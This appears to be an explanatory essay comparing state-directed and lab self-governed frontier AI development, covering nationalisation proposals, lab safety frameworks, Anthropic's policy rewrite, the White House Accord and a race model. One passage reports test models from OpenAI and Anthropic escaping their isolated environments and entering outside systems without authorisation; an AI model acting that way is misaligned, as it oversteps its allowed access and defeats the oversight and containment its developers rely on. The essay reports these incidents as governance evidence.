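# State-directed and lab self-governed development of frontier AI

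## The two models and the arrangements between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. Private companies do most of that work, and those that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called labs. Training requires computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips that fill whole data centres. It produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers, especially Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download. The leading labs in the United States keep even their older weights closed, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Unpublished weights can be stolen, so they need to be guarded.

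Proposals for who should run frontier AI development range between two models. Under lab self-governance, a lab writes and applies its own rules on what it trains and releases, and can change them. Under the state-directed model, a government decides what frontier AI gets built, by whom and on what conditions. The government need not own the developer, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from overlooking this.

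### Owning, controlling and directing

"Nationalisation" strictly means the transfer of a company's ownership and control to the state, but people often use the word for several quite different things. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum, and argues that the real contest is over who has custody of the models and who may release them.

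Ownership is a claim on a company's profits, and it brings votes only if the shares carry them. The US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, becoming its largest single shareholder, and had stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, as Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*. Klaassen reads these purchases as bids for control, though they need not be. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends putting any state stake in an AI company in a separate fund with its votes capped or suspended, so that citizens share in the profits and officials get no say over the models. Even a huge stake can be meant mainly to raise money. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which Wu (2026) discusses in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company to fund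 a yearly payment to every American.

Control is power over particular decisions, especially whether a model is released and to whom. A government can have considerable control over a lab without owning any shares in it. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses this kind of intervention alongside export controls. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that governments will go little further than this. It compares AI to nuclear technology, where states controlled the strategic uses without needing to own the physics.

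Directing research means choosing what to build next and how much compute goes to safety work instead of to a larger model. Even if an official can block a release, the lab still chooses what to develop. To direct the work, a government has to employ the researchers, pay them under a contract that specifies its goals, or control something they need, such as chips.

### Five arrangements

Governments can hold these powers in different amounts, which gives a scale. Five points on it are enough for comparison.

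| Arrangement | Owner of the developer | Who decides on release | Who directs the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab self-governance | Private investors | The lab | The lab |
| Regulated private development | Private investors | The lab, within general laws | The lab |
| State-steered private labs | Private investors, sometimes with a state stake | The lab and officials, case by case | Mostly the lab, with state priorities pressed on it |
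| Contractor-run state project | The state owns the site and the work | The state | The state sets goals, the contractor does the science |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The state |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of lab self-governance. A lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it does when it finds them, are usually called a safety framework. OpenAI's sets thresholds, which OpenAI wrote and can change, that trigger stronger controls when a model becomes highly capable in hacking, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI itself.

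Regulated private development leaves the lab in charge but puts it under laws that apply to everyone. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which Kalash cites, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes liability no-fault, so an injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless. No official reviews a model before release, so the lab decides whether to release it and pays damages if it does harm.

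With state-steered labs, officials deal with particular companies instead of relying on general law. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 is an example, as is China's much denser system, which The Cairo Review calls "state steering". Movement into and through this part of the scale is called soft nationalisation, in which the state gains control over labs through contracts, orders, licences and stakes, without full ownership. The Cairo Review expects this to happen in stages in the United States. Officials would first require disclosure of test results, large computing clusters and incidents, and later make some training runs and releases conditional on permission. Classified development work, secure sites for selected models and government priority on chips and power would follow. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed or a crisis hit.

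The best example of a contractor-run state project comes from outside AI. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell manages and operates Sandia National Laboratories under contract for the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, according to the acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by a Sandia employee. Nobody has built the AI equivalent. The closest proposal is probably the US-led allied public-private partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The plan would not ban private training, but chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively. Licensed buyers would get them after the partnership had trained its model, so a lab that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to join. The paper acknowledges the drawback that perhaps four frontier projects would be reduced to perhaps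 one, which would be more bureaucratic.

No leading American lab has been fully nationalised, and advocates of nationalisation disagree about what would justify it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that the state should take over the labs because they are too dangerous to leave with their owners. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, in a Guardian article that the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised in August 2026, argue that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable, because the labs would be worth keeping even if their business failed.

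*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a "Light-Touch" world of private labs with a US national project and rates the danger of losing control of AI as high in both. The national project scores better on misuse, because one guarded programme leaks less than an open market, but worse on war and on the risk of a bad regime becoming entrenched. The arrangements in the table therefore don't run in order from reckless to careful. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt over either course, and someone less worried about misaligned AI would rate the danger of losing control differently. The tradeoff they describe between fewer leaks and more concentrated power doesn't depend on whether a halt is a good idea.

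### Where the state proposal came from

The idea of a state project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work) reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long series of essays. One chapter, *The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner was also an AI investor, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

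Aschenbrenner predicts that model capabilities will keep jumping. A shock, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or the discovery that Chinese spies have been inside the labs, will then push the US government into late but sudden action. Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power, the labs will merge in a nominally voluntary deal, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He thinks no company alone can keep its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thinks that a chief executive should not command what amounts to the most powerful weapon in the world, and that commercial rivals should not have to agree among themselves on when to slow down.

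Aschenbrenner says he is describing what will happen, not recommending it, but he also calls the project the only sane option, which is hard to read as only a forecast. The project is also less statist than its reputation suggests. It would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government. He concedes in a footnote that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts of a nuclear weapon but never hold a finished one. On the scale above, the project falls somewhere between steered labs and a contractor-run project. The forecast runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed. As of December 2026, officials have shown some of the alarm he predicted, but there has been no merger and there is no secure site.

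Five months after the essays, the proposal had official backing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its *2024 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Opening Statement of Chairman Robin Cleveland* (2024) records the commissioners' unanimous approval of the whole annual report. The list proposes two actions for the program. Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority class for defence orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of others.

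The commission's proposal is a procurement programme. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would go through contracts with AI companies, as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had gone through contracts with industry, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were risks but said it would be better for the US government to have the capability than for China's to have it. The commission's definition of AGI is also unclear. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but also says they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. AI systems may meet the first standard years before the second. The commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* opens with a different proposal, a single agency for export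 controls and sanctions.

The third source is a remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on X around the start of March 2026. He was taking questions while renegotiating the terms on which the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models, and Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Altman wrote "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that in the same session he said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

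Altman has floated several ideas for state involvement that don't form a single plan. In November 2025 he suggested that governments might build and own their own AI infrastructure, as The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports. By July 2026, in talks that Engadget describes, the idea was a 5 percent state stake in OpenAI, provided the other big developers gave one too. A state project would put a government in charge of the research, but state-owned data centres or a state share of private profits would not.

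### The United States in December 2026

The United States leaves labs to govern themselves on paper, but the government sometimes steers them in practice. The Cairo Review notes that an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and asked labs to voluntarily show the government their strongest models 30 days before release. Testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also voluntary. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is a pledge that the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its first deadline, for hiring an outside auditor, is December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Binding regulation exists mainly in states such as California, Colorado and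 New York, and Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence"* reports that a federal order of December 2025 set up a task force to fight such laws in court. Yet the federal government has also ordered access to one lab's models shut off and chosen who could preview another's. The Cairo Review judges that formal nationalisation is not close but that soft nationalisation has begun. That seems right, though the steering has come in bursts and without a settled procedure.

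### Six functions

Wherever a country sits on the scale, its arrangement can work only if it specifies who sets the direction of the work, who pays, who checks safety, who can stop the work, who guards the weights, and who answers to the public. An arrangement that leaves any of these open is not yet coherent.

Arrangements often settle some of these questions and leave others open. The commission's programme would have Congress pay and would set a direction, the race to AGI, but neither of its two listed actions covers safety checks, the power to stop, custody of the weights or public accountability. Under the voluntary review, finding a serious flaw in a model does not give a government tester the power to hold its release. When officials did step in over Fable, The Cairo Review found that labs, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them,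 and that it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

Aschenbrenner's project does better. Congress funds it, a government chain of command sets direction and can halt the work, and the intelligence agencies help protect the weights. For public accountability, the chapter at least suggests Senate confirmation of key officials, to avoid a repeat of the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress and even from the vice president. The project is weakest on safety, which Aschenbrenner is not confident a government project would handle competently. He also writes of the project's organisation and its checks and balances that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out".

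Under lab self-governance, most roles are easy to assign, because the lab does nearly everything itself and investors pay. But the model lacks a good answer on the public's role and a checker who doesn't work for the lab. Full nationalisation can also lack an independent checker. Kalash, discussing government stakes of a few percent, warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless firm barriers separate the roles. A state that owned the whole lab would need those barriers between the officials who want the next model and the officials who may have to refuse it.

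## How labs govern themselves

The main tool of lab self-governance is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers that have one, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In most frameworks, the lab promises certain protections if tests find a dangerous capability. Much depends on who judges the test results and what happens if the protections aren't ready.

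### One model through a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as that which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability as that which could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. An unreleased model can still do damage if someone steals it or if it escapes from a test.

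Over a few days in early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, showed large gains in hacking and in writing software autonomously. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. The company had not shown that Astra had reached that level, but it decided to tell the public then instead of waiting for a firmer answer.

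Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, next reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 text did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical thresholds. The framework required OpenAI to act during the development of a Critical model, but left most of the details to be decided at the time.

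Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra's possible rating and a separate incident involving the AI-hosting company Hugging Face had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. By November, OpenAI had publicly released a later version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The framework led OpenAI to warn the public about its own product before release, but it gave no one outside the company a vote on what to do next.

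### Who decides, and who can change the rule

The other two big labs also keep the decision inside the company, though they organise it differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical capability | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Critical Capability Levels |
| What follows | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Planned protections for each threshold, and a published Risk Report every three to six months | A written safety case before broad release |
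| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can change the rule | OpenAI | The board, on a proposal from the same two people | Google DeepMind |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management. However, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other labs' models are already about as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve it. This additional requirement is sensible because a lab in a race can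 nearly always make that argument.

Under Google DeepMind's simpler rule, a designated internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before the model goes into wide use, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), adds "tracked" capability levels in certain domains to the critical ones, a change that Google DeepMind (2025) describes in an update to an older announcement. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new levels and a higher security standard as improvements, but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

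All three labs can rewrite their own rules, and Anthropic does so often. It has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) tightened the policy by giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It has also loosened the policy. In February, it promised to show the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but by July it was promising them to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. None of these changes is sinister, and a policy that never changed would be useless within a year. But a rule that a company can rewrite in a few weeks only binds it if rewriting the rule would hurt the company, in reputation or in some other way.

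### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

The most important rewrite took effect on February 24, 2026. The previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each dangerous capability. ASL-3 protected against misuse and against theft of the weights by criminals and most other attackers, but not by a state specifically targeting the company. ASL-4 security was meant to stop states too. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide, the company would try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the security was ready.

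Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, went through the new text item by item for the research group GovAI. Anthropic made these cuts:

- It removed the pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and with it the implied promise to pause.
- It moved security against theft by states out of its own commitments and into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
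- It stopped specifying ASL tiers for future models.
- It merged two thresholds for AI that does AI research into one, set at about the level of the higher, and dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" on the risks of misaligned models at the lower one.
- It took radiological and nuclear weapons off the list of risks, along with hacking, which it had only had under assessment.

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also kept a narrower promise to delay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if the company is clearly in the lead, or has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments for their own models, it will hold back a highly capable model until it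 can make such an argument itself. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with demanding protections that it might relax if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were out before it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the protections at higher levels. Behind these reasons is the argument that if careful labs pause and careless ones don't, the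 careless ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund argue that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. This is a good argument for the change, probably a better one than the ambiguity of the tests. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 line, it applied the protections anyway, at a cost it called reasonable.

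The evidence that the higher protections are impossible is weaker than it looks, because it concerns a stricter standard than the minimum Anthropic had promised. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the security standard SL5 "currently not possible", but the commitment that Anthropic moved to the industry list corresponds to SL4, one level down. SL5 has some relevance because the old policy warned that its top threshold might need something stronger than ASL-4.

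Much of the argument since has been about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if others did not adopt similar commitments. A footnote in the old policy did contain an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what others did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers the change a broken promise and adds that many people had relied on that promise when making important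 decisions.

Both accounts can be true. The footnote gave Anthropic a way out, and the company let people believe there wasn't one. Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to support it because they decided an honest policy is better than one the company would not follow. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

### The first threshold under the new rules

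In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached the highest threshold in the new policy, the one for automated research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that plausibly have to do with automation. It defines a dramatic speed-up as two years' worth of progress at the normal rate in a single year. If the lab uses 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since doubling the inputs to research need not double the output.

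The announcement came in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed between filings. On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about that model alone, not the overall trend.

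METR had already looked at the same question from inside the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR's calculation from the private version of the report puts the speed-up at a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic was still below the threshold in July.

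Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would show other labs how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real drawback of disclosure, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

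Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or AI systems. It does not require the company to stop anything. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate progress would have required, at minimum, security good enough to keep out states. It is unclear whether Anthropic must seek outside review, because that duty applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's determination was about models it expects to have.

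Softer goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building an in-house system at least as good at breaking its biological-weapons filters as all the outside hackers in its bounty programme. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an assessment of the company's risk analysis by Claude, its own model.

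### Who can overrule the chief executive

A lab's top executives usually make the final decisions under a framework, so it matters who can remove them. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to force them to, because only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce it.

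When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors, though it held only about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the Foundation's board can order stronger protections and even halt a release. The company's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. On paper, these rules constrain the company more than anything in its Preparedness Framework. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people ran the company and oversaw it. Staff and investors may also be able to force the nonprofit to reverse its decisions. After its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November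 2023, pressure from both groups brought him back within five days.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune described the terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), after the company filed to go public on October 26. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The founders lose control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

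Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, which was presumably part of the intent, but it also protects the founders from investors who think they are being reckless. The trustees are the only real check. They can change the board over time, but they have no direct vote on a release except in the special case about rivals' models. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary business corporation, and has neither a trust nor a nonprofit above it.

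### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 sets a common four-layer structure for the six companies that signed it, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in both training and use, and that prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

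This is a respectable design, similar to the one banks use for financial risk. It would give each signatory an outside auditor with a route to the board. But the accord contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). It also specifies no common method of testing, according to Business Standard, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

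The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams by December 31, which is also the deadline for hiring auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before there is an agreed minimum to audit against, and the companies will strongly influence what that minimum is.

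### The record so far

Outside graders have given the labs low marks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, published its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave no company higher than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. An institute that wanted faster development would have weighted the criteria differently. But the April 2026 analysis of Google DeepMind's framework, a close reading of the text, reached a compatible conclusion. It found useful detail on capabilities but little outside accountability.

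The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than the labs' promises because they show what happened. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and entered outside systems, Business Standard reports. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino. Frameworks that focus on release protect the public from a product, but in these incidents the danger came from models the labs were still testing. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's reports on internal models do cover that stage, but they did not prevent the escapes.

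Self-governance also depends on managers listening to their staff. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, and it complicates frameworks built around release.

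The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, took the criticism public on November 18 with a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February revision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) describes signatories ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 names. The range of signatories shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but they would not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

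### Two industries that tried it earlier

Other industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by the end of the decade the main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours. In those years the association did not require outside inspections, and it had no practice of punishing members that fell short.

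Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared toxic releases by members and non-members, using the figures American chemical plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996 and weighting each substance by its toxicity. Members did not improve faster than non-members. If anything, they improved more slowly, and firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to have joined. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could hide behind the programme's reputation because it did not penalise members that ignored its codes. The study measured pollution but not major accidents, so it can't rule out benefits in areas it didn't measure.

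American nuclear operators regulated themselves more successfully. In 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other plants, inspect and grade each site about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so a badly run utility is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. This measures reliability more than safety, and tougher regulation and changes in the electricity market also contributed to the increase.

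The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why the operators put up with this. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed every plant in the country, so each company had a stake in how the others ran theirs. AI labs are in a partly similar position, since a disaster at one would prompt regulators to act against all of them. But the chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, and that did not make them behave responsibly.

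The nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close plants. For years the institute had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The plant was still closed when the institute told the utility's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could write an equally damning report about a lab, but the report would go to a committee of the lab's own board, and no federal agency has a comparable general power to keep the lab shut until it fixes the problem.

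## Competition between labs and the effect of merging them

A lab that writes its own rules still competes with other labs, and it may come to think that its caution only lets a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Governments make it too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the Trump administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. Merging the labs into one national project would remove the domestic competitors but leave the foreign ones, who might try harder in response.

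### How a race wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

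A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team succeeding first at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by dropping below s − D. Winning that way is worth at most s − D to the rival, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival gets 1 − e when it does. So the rival will overtake if

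s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions only up to D/e. It has no reason to take fewer, since it is already winning and fewer precautions would only raise the chance of disaster. Its safety level is s = min(1, D/e), which matches the paper's formula for the top team in a race of any size. Because e here is the rival's enmity, even a leader with no ill will has to cut corners if the team behind it can't bear to lose.

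Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity at its maximum, the paper's formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 percent for five. But extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

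It also helps if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The two figures then fall to 50 and 80 percent. This complicates lab self-governance, which relies on labs telling the public what their models can do, because rivals get the same information. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also hinders the trust that any agreement between the teams would need.

### A merger in the model

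Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But if another country has its own project, a merged national project still has someone to race against. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Race | Lead D | Rival's enmity e | Safety level s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domestic labs | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merged project, foreign rival close behind | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
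| Merged project, foreign rival further back | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

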